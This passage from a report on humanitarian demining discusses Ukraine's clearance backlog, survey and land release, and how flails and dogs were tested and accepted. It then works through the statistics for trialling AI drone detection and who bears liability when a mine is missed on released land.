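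Leaving land unused costs money too. Mines and other explosives affect 67 per cent of Ukraine's agricultural areas and cost the country 11.2 billion dollars a year, according to UN DCO's *Clearing the Path for the Future*. By comparison, Ukraine's demining sector has received 1.5 billion dollars since the full-scale invasion began, according to Digi24. Faster clearance could not recover the full annual loss, because some of the land lies near the front, where farmers could not work safely even without mines.

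### Would clearing the world take 1,100 years?

Dulce Rubio (2024), in *Identification of hazardous areas for priority landmine clearance*, writes that ridding the world of landmines would take some 1,100 years if work continued at the same pace, but gives no calculation or source. The figure probably dates from the 1990s, when a widely repeated estimate put 110 million mines in the ground and another put removals at 100,000 a year, which works out to exactly 1,100 years.

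Area is a better basis than the number of mines for estimating how long clearance will take, because deminers spend most of their time searching land. According to MAG, organisations cleared 175.39 square kilometres of mined land in 2024, 26 per cent less than the record set the year before. At that rate, deminers would clear about 193,000 square kilometres in 1,100 years. The Sheffield researcher's 5,000 square kilometres would take 29 years at the same rate, close to his estimate of 34.

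The 29-year estimate is too short because the figure of 5,000 square kilometres predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Adding all 132,076 square kilometres that Ukraine lists as at risk raises the estimate to about 780 years, which is still well short of 1,100 and assumes all of that land needs clearance. If only 5 per cent of it does, the total is 66 years. If the share is 20 to 30 per cent, as Ukrainian officials expect, the total is roughly 180 to 250 years. Most of the difference between these estimates comes from how much land needs searching, which surveyors would have to determine.

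All of these figures assume that clearance continues at the same pace and nobody lays more mines. Poland, which has left the mine ban treaty, intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines. Optimistic forecasts have failed. In 2014 experts told The Christian Science Monitor that landmines could be almost gone within a decade. In *Clear mines*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines objected to talk of "hundreds of years" and believed most countries in the treaty could finish before 2025. Katrin Atkins, a senior researcher at the Landmine Monitor, now says that "2030 seems to be the new 2025", as APP reports.

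### Searching land that holds nothing

Much of the delay in returning land comes from suspicion of land that contains no explosives. Heslop argues that Ukraine defines contaminated land too broadly and may waste time and money demining places that were never dangerous. In the Guardian report that Digi24 relays, he says a field is contaminated only if it contains explosives, and Russian occupation does not prove that it does.

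Non-technical survey has returned far more of Ukraine's land than clearance has. By October 2025 it had led officials to declare 37,000 square kilometres of formerly occupied territory available for use, according to *Оператори протимінної діяльності нарощують темпи розмінування* (2025) in the government newspaper Uriadovy Kurier. Mine action operators cleared 38 square kilometres in 2024 and had cleared nearly 150 in 2025 by that point.

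Teams also appear to search a lot of nearly empty ground. In October 2026, Ukrainian military and transport units cleared 1,804 hectares and found 336 explosive items, according to Defence Ministry figures in LB.ua. That is about one item for every 54,000 square metres, whereas HALO's team at Ivankiv found one for every 650. The low rate gives some idea of how much work a more accurate survey could save. It does not prove that the searches were unnecessary, since one mine is enough to make a field unusable and nobody knew beforehand where the items were.

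If a survey of the imaginary district correctly shows that 15 of its 20 square kilometres contain no mines, deminers can search the other five in two and a half years at their usual pace. If people use released land three times as much, total civilian casualties fall from 10.9 to 3.6 without replacing any deminers with machines. But if the survey wrongly releases land holding 5 per cent of the mines, the total rises to about 9.4 and most of the gain disappears, so a bad survey can do as much harm as a bad detector.

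AI could help surveyors choose where to look, as the risk-estimating tool RELand does. In tests on Colombian data, Dulce Rubio and colleagues ranked map cells by risk and counted the empty cells that came before each mined one. The average was 132 with RELand and 227 with a simpler model that stands in for current practice, though results varied widely between municipalities. Dulce Rubio concludes that the system halves clearance time. The average does not quite show this, because it covers all the mined cells, and a team cannot finish until it reaches the last one. The team also does not know which cell is last, so it still needs a reason to stop. The tests are better evidence that RELand helps teams reach dangerous land sooner. A field test in Colombia also found three mines in one of RELand's priority areas.

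A small trial by Norwegian People's Aid, in which software seemed to speed up image analysis, also suggests that AI can help at this stage. But not every organisation has the tools. A State Emergency Service team near HALO's site in the Kharkiv region surveys with drones but cannot yet use AI to analyse the pictures, its head of mechanised demining told the Guardian.

Better information will not help if institutions have reasons to keep land on the list. According to Digi24, Ihor Bezkaravainyi, the deputy economy minister in charge of demining, blames slow reform on agencies that fear losing responsibility and power under a new law. Some companies may also profit from land that looks dangerous. Rzeczpospolita reports that in April 2026 police arrested the heads of a demining firm suspected of burying mines in Kherson region land that others had already cleared, then pretending to find them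 to avoid losing their payment.

Heslop thinks some land that contains explosives may be better left alone, because clearing it could do more environmental harm than a few scattered mines. After the First World War, France closed more than 1,000 square kilometres of former battlefield as too dangerous or too costly to clear. About 100 square kilometres remain closed and are among the most biodiverse places in the country.

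### Fields that teams may not enter

On 26 October 2026 Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced that the national mine action authority had restricted new humanitarian demining in parts of six regions: Donetsk, Dnipropetrovsk, Kherson, Mykolaiv, Kharkiv and Sumy. According to LB.ua, the restriction applies where work has not yet begun on land that is contaminated, or suspected to be, 20 to 50 kilometres from the front or the Russian border. Deputy Defence Minister Vasyl Shkurakov said it balanced deminers' safety with the needs of communities near the front.

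Some demining continues there, according to UNN's *Restrictions on demining have been introduced near the front line*. Teams are to finish work they have already started if security allows and they do not get in the army's way. Regional military administrations and demining organisations can request exceptions. Within 50 kilometres of the front or the border, priority goes to urgent tasks such as making evacuation routes safe and giving people access to shelters. The authority will review the decision as conditions change.

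Initial non-technical surveys of communities are also suspended throughout the 50-kilometre zone. Government teams will carry out targeted surveys there instead and may call in non-profit organisations if they cannot cope. Some suspect land will stay on the list longer, even if it contains no explosives, because nobody will gather the evidence to remove it.

These fields are closed because of the danger from missiles and drones, so dropping the requirement for a human search would not reopen them. A machine whose operator could stay more than 50 kilometres away might help. A drone that photographed the fields without a team nearby might also help, but HALO has already lost several drones to jamming and false navigation signals.

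## How machines and dogs won limited acceptance, and what AI would have to show

Machines were candidates to take over a deminer's search before AI was. Armies beat the ground with chains to set off mines in both world wars, and when humanitarian demining began at the end of the 1980s, engineers hoped that a machine would eventually clear a minefield by itself. By 2004 manufacturers and operators had largely given up on this, according to *A Study of Mechanical Application in Demining* (2004) from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD). Most machines by then prepared the ground for deminers and dogs, and a few did more.

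### Chains, teeth and buckets

A flail is a rotating shaft hung with lengths of chain, often tipped with hammers, on the front of an armoured vehicle. A good strike detonates or smashes the mine. But the chains buckle as they drag through the soil, and the flail can leave narrow ridges untouched. It also piles up loose earth, which can bury a missed mine too deep for some metal detectors. The flail can also pick up a mine and throw it, sometimes onto ground that was previously safe. Operators told GICHD that this was rare, but its exact frequency was unknown.

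Driving a flail slowly lets its chains hit each metre of ground more times. Operators also got better results when the chains dug about 10 centimetres deep or slightly less, though many contracts required 20 centimetres. Stones wider than about 5 centimetres shield the mines beneath them.

A tiller has a heavy drum with steel teeth that chew up the soil to a chosen depth. It destroys only what the teeth reach. Some operators have seen loose soil build up in front of the drum, and a mine can roll along in it to the edge of the field. In 2002 and 2003, a German army tiller detonated or broke up about 80 anti-personnel mines near Bagram airbase in Afghanistan. Polish engineers who searched the ground afterwards found two Iranian YM-1 mines intact. This type goes off only under pressure that lasts at least a second, and the teeth passed over too quickly.

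Excavation is slower and more certain. An armoured loader scoops up the soil to the depth where surveyors expect mines and carries it to a hard, flat area. There the driver spreads it out for deminers to inspect, or a sieve or rock crusher processes it. GICHD considered it undisputed that this leaves the ground free of ordnance to the depth of the digging. It knew of no other machine that the sector used as its main means of clearance. The HALO Trust had used machines on almost 12 square kilometres by March 2003, and people who later used the land had reported no missed mines.

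A camera with an AI model removes nothing, so it cannot be accepted on the same grounds as an excavator, which removes everything in its path. Dogs are a closer precedent for AI, but tests of the machines are better documented.

### What the machine tests found

In late 2002 Sweden's demining centre, SWEDEC, tested two flails and a tiller, each on 900 dummy mines with live igniters. There were 100 mines for each combination of soil (farm soil, sand or gravel) and depth (on the surface, 10 centimetres down or 20 centimetres down). Each machine made one pass at a speed and digging depth its manufacturer chose. Inspectors then sorted the mines by whether the machine had destroyed them, knocked off the igniter, damaged them or left them working.

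The two flails detonated significantly more mines than the tiller. GICHD found no significant effect of soil or depth. In a separate test with ten mines on overgrown ground, the tiller detonated all ten, more than either flail. GICHD took this as a sign that vegetation can make a large difference, but ten mines are too few to confirm it.

Croatia could measure how well demining machines performed in real minefields because its law required a second search after every machine. In 2002 its machines encountered 2,004 mines, detonating 63 per cent, damaging 33 per cent and leaving fewer than 4 per cent untouched. All the untouched mines were in places where a machine had only cut the vegetation, so by this count the machines that broke the ground at least damaged every mine in their path.

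That is a very good result, but the reports did not record whether the damaged mines could still explode, and the 2,004 would not include any mine that both the machine and the second search missed. The machines also detonated or broke up few unexploded shells and similar ordnance.

A machine's results can vary enormously with the type of mine. In Mozambique, a demining company drove an armoured vehicle with steel wheels over minefields to set off the mines. It detonated 89 to 96 per cent of two common plastic-cased types, the PMN-1 and PMN-2, but only 7 or 8 per cent of PMD-6 mines, whose wooden cases rot quickly. GICHD wanted tests with at least 800 targets for each machine, and much better records from the field.

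### When someone has to follow the machine

IMAS 09.50, the international standard on mechanical demining, classifies machines by their intended purpose, according to GICHD's *A Handbook of Mechanical Demining* (2009). A flail built to destroy mines is therefore a "mine clearance machine" whether or not anyone accepts its work as clearance. A separate document, CWA 15832 (2008), covers whether people or dogs must search the ground again. Interested organisations agreed it through the European standards body CEN.

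Countries have answered the question differently. Croatia required follow-on everywhere. In Kosovo, the UN-run coordination centre sent deminers only to areas known to contain mines and used machines where the evidence was weak. If a machine found no sign of mines, the centre considered the area clear. Searching all 360 square kilometres of suspected land by hand would have taken an estimated 30 to 50 years. In southern Lebanon, if a flail set off a mine in an area thought to be low-risk, deminers cleared 100 square metres around the explosion rather than the whole field.

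The Croatian figures help explain why this can be reasonable. If a machine detonates 63 per cent of mines, the chance that it passes over a single mine without an explosion is 37 per cent. With three mines, the chance of no explosion falls to 5 per cent, and with five it is under 1 per cent. This assumes that all mines are equally likely to explode, which the PMD-6 shows can be badly wrong. But where the assumption roughly holds, a machine that would be unacceptable for clearing a minefield can be quite good at revealing whether there is one. The 2009 handbook makes a similar distinction, saying that a machine used for technical survey may need no follow-on under certain conditions, depending on the level of threat.

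*Mechanical Demining* (2020), the national standard from the Lebanon Mine Action Center (LMAC), allows teams to use a machine to find the limits of a low-threat area if the machine reliably processes the soil to 15 centimetres and a follow-up search comes after it. Where explosive hazards are expected, teams must search again before they declare the land cleared. LMAC requires this because machines built to detonate pressure-activated mines rarely do so reliably, and very rarely detonate other munitions.

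Acceptance of machines can also shrink, as it has in Lebanon. In the early 2000s, the Lebanese army let flails do all the clearance in scattered minefields, to reduce casualties. One likely reason the rules later became stricter is the 2006 war, which left southern Lebanon littered with cluster munitions. The 2020 standard still lets approved machines go over land that people have already cleared, to raise confidence in the manual search.

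Using a machine first can also make the second search harder. When a flail detonates a metal mine, it scatters thousands of splinters that set off metal detectors and traces of explosive that confuse dogs. The UN centre in southern Lebanon suspected that flails were making one type of Israeli mine more sensitive, although similar accidents had happened where no flail had been used. A drone avoids these problems because it doesn't disturb the ground.

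### How dogs qualify

Dogs and manual deminers were the two mainstays of clearance when GICHD wrote its 2004 study. A dog's performance depended on the weather, how much explosive vapour had reached the surface, the dog's training and its relationship with the handler. GICHD noted that the limits of these influences were not clearly understood, so nobody could say exactly when a dog would fail. The sector had accepted dogs without being able to fully explain their performance, which weakens the argument that AI must be explainable before anyone can use it.

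The sector requires dogs to pass a test. Procedures differ between countries, but typically the authority buries real mines without fuzes, early enough for the scent to reach the surface. The dog then searches the area with its handler, who does not know where the mines are. The dog has to indicate every mine and may give only a few false alarms. The pair repeats the test at regular intervals, and a dog that changes handlers has to qualify again. In the field, the handler checks the dog on a known target before work, and a second dog often searches the same ground.

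One such test is weak evidence, because a dog that finds only 70 per cent of mines will still pass an eight-mine test about once in 17 attempts. Much of the confidence in dogs comes from repeated tests, the second dog and years of experience with follow-up searches.

Testing every dog on hundreds of mines would make little sense, because each result would apply to only one dog. One large test of an AI model could serve every organisation that uses the same version with the same camera and procedure, so the cost per user would be small. But the authority would need to test the model again each time the developer retrains it.

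### Three ways to reduce a field

The 2021 UNMAS note on all reasonable effort gives three example criteria that a country might set for reducing land, which means releasing it after technical survey. A team could run a tiller over the whole area and then cover it all again with a second method, search at least 25 per cent of the area by hand, or take one dog over all of it.

Only the second option requires a search by deminers, and it leaves up to three-quarters of the ground unsearched. All the options require the method to give enough confidence, whoever or whatever does the searching. These are only examples, and they apply to reduction, not clearance. The same note also describes a fictional country, based on real experience, that is stricter about dogs. If the first dog finds nothing, another dog, a machine or a team of deminers follows.

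The 25 per cent option relies heavily on what surveyors already know. If ten mines lie scattered at random, a perfect search of a quarter of the field will miss all of them about 6 per cent of the time. With only one mine, that rises to 75 per cent. The option works much better where soldiers laid mines in rows and deminers can cut lanes across them.

On this logic, the standard for AI looks low. A drone that photographs the whole field, paired with a model that finds 30 per cent of the mines, will on average find more mines than a perfect search of a quarter of the field. Many image models find more than 30 per cent, even on unfamiliar ground.

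But the comparison is unfair to the deminers. The quarter of the field they search is a sample of everything their detectors can register, including buried mines. If the field holds 40 buried metal mines, they will almost certainly come across at least one. The drone cannot see any of them, however much of the surface it covers. An authority therefore needs a separate detection rate for each kind of mine that might be there.

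### How many targets a trial needs

Under the 2026 land-release standard, remote sensing counts as technical survey only after a proper trial. The detection rate to be shown determines how many mines the trial must include.

Suppose a system finds each mine with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all *n* mines in a trial is *dⁿ*. An authority that wants 95 per cent confidence should make the trial hard enough that a system with a true rate no better than *d* would pass at most 5 per cent of the time:

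*dⁿ* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *d*

When *d* is close to 1, this is roughly 3 divided by the miss rate. Allowing one miss makes the trial easier to pass but also larger.

| Detection rate to show | Targets needed, no misses | Targets needed, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.6% | 748 | 1,185 |

By the same formula, a perfect score on *n* targets shows a rate of at least 0.05 to the power 1/*n*, so finding 100 out of 100 shows only 97.0 per cent. The Swedish tests had 100 mines in each combination of soil and depth, so even a machine that destroyed them all could not have shown a higher rate for any one combination. GICHD's minimum of 800 targets is just enough to show 99.6 per cent, if the machine misses nothing and the authority accepts an average over all the conditions.

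For an AI system, the numbers apply to each type of mine in each condition. Five types in four kinds of ground cover make 20 combinations. Showing 95 per cent in every one takes 1,180 targets, and showing 99.6 per cent takes 14,960. Few developers could afford the second trial. A developer could instead claim less, such as two types of mine on bare soil, and leave the rest of the land to other methods.

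A trial that allows no misses can also fail good systems. A system that finds 99.6 per cent of mines has only a 30 per cent chance of finding all 299 in the trial for a 99 per cent detection rate. It would need a true rate of about 99.9 per cent to have a three-in-four chance of passing. A larger trial that allows a few misses is fairer, though more expensive.

Repeated attempts create the opposite problem. A system whose true rate is exactly 99 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of passing once, but a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries. The authority should therefore know about every attempt, including failed ones.

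### The old standard of 99.6 per cent

In *Quality Standards for Demining*, Trevelyan (2000), an engineer at the University of Western Australia, describes 99.6 per cent as the standard that the UN and its agencies had adopted for humanitarian mine clearance. The figure probably dates from the first UN standards, which UNMAS issued in March 1997 after a working group had developed principles proposed in Denmark. By 2000 several writers had criticised the figure and the UN was redrafting its standards. Trevelyan saw "little intellectual foundation" on which to build a new standard. He also asked how anyone could measure the quality that deminers achieved.

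The clearance rate is hard to measure because nobody knows how many mines a field held to begin with. If deminers find 249 mines and miss one, they have cleared 99.6 per cent of the mines, but they cannot know that.

A Norwegian defence research paper, *Quality and equipment considerations in humanitarian demining*, argues that in realistic situations, clearing 99.6 per cent of mines is not enough to stop them from being the leading cause of death in a cleared region. It recommends using several tools with independent errors, one after another, on the same ground. A percentage is also an odd measure of safety, because the number of mines left depends on how many there were. At 99.6 per cent, a field that held 1,000 mines still has four on average, while 24 out of 25 fields that held ten mines have none.

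The UN replaced these standards with the first IMAS in October 2001. The current definition of clearance gives no percentage, so an authority that wants to test AI has to choose a rate itself. It might choose 99.6 per cent because the figure is familiar, but that could require the AI to find 748 hidden mines in a row, which deminers do not have to do before starting work.

Whether AI should face a harder test than people depends partly on how well human deminers perform. GICHD observed that authorities preferred manual methods because they had more confidence in them. Yet missed mines caused around 18 per cent of the manual demining accidents in an early version of the accident database. At a minefield in Cambodia in 1996, deminers had already searched an area with detectors when a manager noticed that soil seemed to have built up in one spot. He had it dug out by hand, and his team found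 12 anti-personnel mines that lay deeper than the detectors could reliably register.

There is still good reason to test software on more targets than any one deminer is tested on, because its misses can recur in every field where it is used. The fairest test would send working deminers through the same area as the AI system. The authority could then compare the two directly and measure how well manual search works, which it has rarely been able to do.

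### The UN trials in Ukraine

The trials that the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) ran in Ukraine in May 2024 were careful, but they still fell far short of these numbers. A first round in 2023 had covered seven combinations of drone and sensor, according to UNDP's *Innovative technologies could rid Ukraine of landmines in 10 years*.

UNDP laid out two test areas for the second round, as Crowther and Shepel describe. One imitated a confirmed hazardous area, with 27 items in 1.44 hectares of varied vegetation and old trenches. The other imitated a suspected hazardous area, with six items in 5.75 hectares. All the items were real ordnance without explosive, and the organisers recorded each position precisely. Teams could first calibrate their equipment on four more items in a separate area. Each of the seven teams then had two days to fly. Faulty equipment, wind and wartime flight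 bans kept four of them from surveying the larger area.

All the teams used cameras, and some added thermal sensors, magnetometers or metal detectors. The best two teams found more than 55 per cent of the items across both areas. In the smaller area, a team using only cameras found 78 per cent of the surface items and 62 per cent of the plastic ones. A team using cameras and a magnetometer found 71 per cent of the metal items and 67 per cent of the buried ones. No team could reliably find buried plastic mines.

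UNDP's *Humanitarian mine action trials show promise of innovation in Ukraine* highlights the 78 per cent rate for surface items. The published percentages fit an area with 18 items on the surface and nine buried, so the 78 per cent is probably 14 out of 18, and the 67 per cent for buried items is probably six out of nine. With so few items, the true rate for surface items could be as low as 56 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Even a perfect score would have shown only that the true rate was at least 85 per cent.

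Some of the results may also be inflated. Site rules allowed UNDP to place the items only the day before testing began, so freshly dug earth and dying plants probably gave away some of the buried ones. Crowther and Shepel recommend leaving items in the ground for at least a week, preferably a month or more. Scrap metal on the range also made the false alarm rate hard to calculate. They suggest mapping the metal in the soil beforehand and, ideally, building a permanent test site with many more items.

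The trials served UNDP's purpose well, which was to compare the technologies and see what they could contribute. Between them, the teams found every surface item. One team found the only butterfly mine in the 5.75 hectares with the help of AI object recognition. The find is impressive, but one mine is not enough to establish a detection rate. Crowther and Shepel conclude that AI can greatly speed up data processing and that human experts still have to review the results.

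The Odessa Journal reports that at a technology week in Ukraine in 2026, a drone inspected a ruined building, AI built a three-dimensional model and marked the explosives in it, and a ground robot with an arm cleared its own way in and removed them. This shows that unmanned systems can carry out the whole sequence. To find out how often they fail, testers would have to repeat it many times with explosives in places the operators do not know.

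### A trial in stages

A developer who wants an authority to accept AI's result when it finds no mines could build up the evidence in stages, each closer to real demining than the one before.

In the first stage of the trial, an independent body would bury or scatter inert mines of each relevant type, let them settle, and keep their positions secret from the developer and the operators. Before the first flight, the developer would fix the model version, the threshold, the flying height and the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. If a person normally reviews the images, that person would take part, just as a handler takes the test with the dog, so that the trial measures the system as it would be used.

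The independent body would also score the results, using rules it had published in advance. A mark on the map should count as a detection only if it lies within an agreed distance of a mine. The rules also have to limit false alarms, because software that marked every square metre as suspicious would find all 748 mines.

The next stage would repeat the test at sites that the developer has never seen. Mines in one field share the same soil, light and vegetation, so 300 of them are not really 300 independent trials. The formula for mines also applies to sites. If the system meets the standard at all ten of ten randomly chosen sites, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it would meet it at at least 74 per cent of such sites. Raising that figure to 95 per cent would take 59 sites, with the system meeting the standard at every one. Authorities are unlikely to pay for that many, so they would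 probably have to restrict approval to regions similar to those in the trial.

The third stage would take place in real minefields. The system would survey each one first, and the independent body would seal the results. Deminers would then search all the ground, including the parts the system reported as empty, without seeing its map. Any mine they found in those parts would count as a miss. A few planted items would show how many mines the deminers themselves overlook.

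This stage adds less work than it seems to, because deminers would have searched much of this land anyway. How long it takes depends on how densely the items are spread. At the density that HALO's team found at Ivankiv, collecting 299 items would mean searching about 19 hectares. At the much lower density that Ukraine's military and transport units reported for October 2026, it would mean searching about 16 square kilometres. Both figures are for all types together, and collecting enough of a rare type would take far longer.

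If the system passed, the authority could accept its results when it found no mines, but only for the mine types and conditions in the trial, and at first only for land reduction. Deminers would keep searching a random sample of the released ground, which would also show whether performance was slipping as crops grew or armies used new mines. A retrained model would have to be tested on the planted items again before anyone relied on it.

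The authority would also need a plan for mines found after clearance. The UNMAS note gives an example of good practice from its fictional country, where someone found a mine on cleared land. Investigators established that the metal detectors in use could not reliably find that type, the Chinese-designed Type 72, because it contains so little metal. Newer detectors could, so the authority looked up where clearance teams had found Type 72s before and had operators clear those areas again with the new equipment.

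## Who answers for a missed mine

No matter how good the trials are, a few mines will remain in released land, and someone may step on one. "Responsibility" for the injury can mean several things, and the same person may not be responsible in every sense.

Moral responsibility depends on what people knew and what they could have done. A deminer who skips half a metre to finish early has wronged whoever walks there later, but one who searched carefully with a detector that could not register the mine has not. Managers have moral duties too. *Reporting and Investigation of Demining Incidents*, a standard from Cambodia's mine action authority (CMAA), refers to "legal and moral obligations on managers at all levels" to keep the likelihood of harm as low as is realistic.

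The operator, the organisation doing the demining, has a contractual duty to its client, usually to search a given area to a given depth by an agreed procedure. Civil liability is the duty to compensate the injured person, who normally has no contract with anyone involved. Criminal negligence is carelessness serious enough for a prosecutor to bring charges. The state also has a duty under international law to clear its mines.

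### The state's duty under Article 5

Article 5 of the Mine Ban Convention requires each member state to destroy all anti-personnel mines in mined areas under its jurisdiction or control within ten years of the treaty taking effect for that state. States can ask for extensions. Until the mines are gone, the state must mark, monitor and fence the mined areas it knows about to keep civilians out. It can hire others to do the work but remains responsible for meeting these obligations.

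Article 5 of the Mine Ban Convention does not entitle a victim to compensation. According to GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks*, neither that convention nor the Convention on Cluster Munitions addresses liability, which depends on national law. Article 5 also covers only anti-personnel mines, so an anti-tank mine that kills a farmer on a tractor may lead to a lawsuit but does not put the state in breach.

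Making all reasonable effort to find mines does not change a state's duty under the treaty, so the state presumably has to clear an anti-personnel mine that turns up on released land even if nobody was at fault. The treaty does not prescribe a search method, human or automated, and it does not excuse a state when an automated search fails.

### How liability passes to the state

According to the 2021 UNMAS technical note, the operator takes temporary responsibility for the land when an authority assigns a task. The government regains full responsibility at the formal handover. The operator has to supply its records of the work and inspections, which should also show that the community was involved and acknowledges the land's final status.

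A state representative then signs a completion certificate, confirming that the documents are complete and the work meets the required standards. The representative signs in an official capacity, and attending the handover should not make anyone personally liable.

The 2019 version of UNMAS's *IMAS 07.11 Land Release* (2009) ties liability to a breach of agreed policy or procedure. A missed mine does not by itself make the operator liable. If an investigation shows that the operator properly followed the agreed process, the operator is in principle not liable. It is liable in principle if the investigation finds one of the following:

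- gross negligence, recklessness, or wilful or criminal misconduct
- a lack of proper accreditation
- a wilful breach of national standards
- gross procedural errors or a gross departure from the agreed process

Under another principle in the same standard, only an organisation "directly, and currently, responsible" for an area could be liable for injuries there. The more sensible reading is that the handover ends an operator's responsibility for the land but not for earlier misconduct. This is an inference; read alone, the principle would free even a reckless operator from liability on the day of the handover.

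The word "gross" also matters because an operator could satisfy the international standard and still lose in court. GICHD's *A Guide to Liability and Insurance in Mine Action* (2011), which drew on advice from the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law, found that operators are generally liable for negligence even when it is not gross.

National rules differ widely, as GICHD's two publications show. Some of the rules below are old and may have changed.

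| Country and date of the rules | Who answers for a mine missed on released land |
|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | The government, once it has formally accepted the land |
| Laos, 2007 | The operator may have to search again if an investigation finds its work fell short; national law governs compensation |
| Lebanon, 2020 | The operator, but only if an independent investigation finds misconduct or a breach of the process |
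| Mozambique, 2002 | The operator, subject to national law and its contract |
| Croatia, as of 2011 | The state and its mine action centre, regardless of fault; they can recover the money from an operator found responsible |
| France, 1966 law | The state, regardless of fault, where public authorities did the clearance |

Croatia and France apply strict liability, which means the victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless. In France, the state may pay less, or nothing, if the victim's own negligence contributed to the injury.

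### An accident on the cleared hectare

Deminers fully cleared one hectare of the imaginary village field described at the start of this report. Suppose that two years after the handover, a farmer steps on an anti-personnel mine there and loses a foot.

According to *Accidents and field medical provision*, the international standard on accidents requires an investigation when a mine harms a local person, and the investigators must make their report available. But the standard does not make clear who should receive it, and national laws often restrict access to police and military reports. The farmer may therefore struggle to get the report that a claim would depend on. A revised second edition of the standard has since come out, according to Evans (2021) in *International Mine Action Standard 10.60 Safety & Occupational Health*.

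National rules should specify who investigates a missed mine. The national authority has a conflict of interest if it investigates, because it accredited the operator, monitored the work and accepted the land. An outside investigator would be more credible. When the operator is a UN body, a board of inquiry may examine the accident. The United Nations (2026) says officials can consider the board's report when third parties make claims against the UN.

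To determine who is responsible for a missed mine, investigators must first establish whether it was there during the search, since someone may have laid it later or a landslide may have carried it in. Then they compare the task order, which gives the required depth and target size, with the lane records, detector tests, staff qualifications, map of finds and monitoring reports.

If the mine lay 25 centimetres down and the authority required a search to only 15, the operator did what it had agreed to do, and the state is responsible for the remaining risk. Whether the authority chose a sensible depth cannot be judged from the operator's records.

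If the detector instead failed its test at the end of the day and the team leader did not order a new search, that is probably a gross procedural error, so the operator is liable. The deminer who swept the lane may have done nothing wrong. A deminer who deliberately left a strip unsearched and falsified the record is morally responsible and could face prosecution, but the employer would usually have to pay the farmer.

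The authority may also be at fault, for example if its monitors reported an inspection that never took place.

GICHD expects a common-law court hearing a negligence claim to ask whether a careful, competent and accredited organisation would have worked differently, and whether that would have prevented the injury. If the team skipped a detector test but the mine lay below the required search depth, the claim would probably fail even though the team was careless, because testing the detector correctly would not have led the team to find the mine.

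The farmer normally has to prove negligence, but most of the evidence is in the operator's files. To defend itself, the operator needs to show that it was accredited and had qualified staff, that its equipment could find the expected mines, and that its people covered all the ground and corrected any faults they found. An operator with poor records may be unable to prove this even if it searched perfectly.

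The contract determines how the operator and its client divide the cost of a missed mine. Some commercial contracts leave part of the residual risk with the operator after handover. Others require the operator to cover any claim against the client. A farmer injured by a missed mine did not sign the contract, so its terms should not prevent a negligence claim.

Insurance may not help much. Ordinary third-party liability insurance covers negligence during the work, but GICHD considers it unlikely to cover claims that arise after the operator has handed over the site. Insurance for professional advice normally excludes bodily injury. Many liability policies exclude war risks, which is a problem for an organisation that clears old battlefields. A "claims made" policy pays only if the claim arrives while the policy is in force. An operator that let such a policy lapse after finishing work on a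 field would have to pay an injured farmer itself, and a small operator might not be able to.

### Two cases from Bosnia

On 6 February 2000, a mine killed Mustafa Šahman near the village of Vlasinje in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had run the demining there. A company called UNIPAK had supplied dog teams, which worked under a UNHCR supervisor, and the national mine action centre had accredited the dogs.

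GICHD reports that Šahman's family sued all three organisations. They argued that UNHCR and UNIPAK had failed to clear all the mines, and that the mine action centre had been negligent in checking and certifying the land. UNHCR, which had immunity from civil liability, and UNIPAK both dropped out of the lawsuit. In 2004 the court ruled against the mine action centre, and in 2007 a final judgment upheld the ruling. The centre had to pay the family 43,700 convertible marks, about 22,000 euros, plus interest and legal costs.

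The body that checked and certified the land paid, not the organisations that searched it. UNHCR's immunity partly explains this, so the case does not establish a general rule that certifiers pay. The case took more than seven years, but it does show that a court can hold someone liable without finding the individual who missed the mine.

The other case was criminal. Two months after Šahman's death, a mine killed three children in Sarajevo. Prosecutors charged the director of the mine action centre and the head of civil protection with failing to have the minefield marked urgently. The charge carried one to twelve years in prison.

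The court acquitted both men. Their senior positions were not enough for a conviction when they had lacked the means to do the job. The centre had so few warning signs that it had borrowed some from UNHCR, the minefield maps were only 60 per cent reliable, and no international standard then defined how to place the signs. The defendants also said that people had stolen signs already in place.

### The same field after an AI survey

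Now suppose the accident happens in the three hectares released after technical survey, but that a drone photographed the ground instead of a team cutting lanes through it. An AI model marked no mines, an analyst accepted the map and the authority released the land. The farmer steps on a small plastic mine that was lying on the surface.

Gasser warned that AI would raise new liability issues, and this case has more possible defendants than the first. The developer trained the model, the operator chose where to fly and which threshold to use, the analyst accepted the result, and the authority approved the system. Stored photographs and scores can help distinguish their roles. The answers below are inferred from the rules for ordinary searches and are not settled law.

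| What the records show | Who probably answers |
|---|---|
| Long grass hid the mine, and the authority had approved the system only for bare ground | The operator, for using it there |
| Long grass hid the mine, and the authority had approved the system for long grass without testing it | The authority |
| The mine scored 0.25, and the operator had raised the threshold from the approved 0.2 to 0.3 | The operator |
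| The mine was plainly visible but scored near zero, because the developer had falsely claimed to have trained the model on that type | The developer |
| The model marked the mine, and the analyst deleted the mark without looking | The analyst's employer, and perhaps the analyst |
| The developer changed the model after approval without telling anyone | The developer |

More than one party can be at fault for a missed mine. An operator that agreed to check the model version before each survey still bears some blame for using an unapproved one, even if the developer sent the update.

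The hardest case is when everyone did what they promised. Suppose the developer claimed a detection rate of 95 per cent, an independent trial confirmed it, and the operator worked within the approved conditions. The missed mine was one of the expected five in every hundred. By the logic of the international standard, this is residual risk and the state is responsible for it, as it is when careful deminers miss a mine. The authority decided that 95 per cent was good enough, so it should be able to explain why.

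An operator can use that defence only if the country has rules for AI surveys to follow. Without such rules, a court would have to decide what a careful operator would have done with a new technology. An authority that wants operators to use AI would therefore help them by first setting out where and with which settings they may use it, and what must happen before they release the land.

A faulty model can also cost much more than a single lawsuit. In 2011, Lebanon's rules required an operator to return if anyone found an item of ordnance within three months of completion, and to clear 10,000 square metres around it. This makes sense when the cause may be a careless team or an overlooked group of mines. But a model's misses can recur wherever the same version is used, so the operator may have to recheck hundreds of fields. The contract should specify who pays for that.

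Insurers would probably worry about this too. GICHD explains that some policies cap the total payment for all claims in a period, while others apply the full limit to each event. Coverage with a total cap may be enough for occasional, unrelated accidents but may run out quickly if one fault injures people in many places.

### The records an AI survey would need

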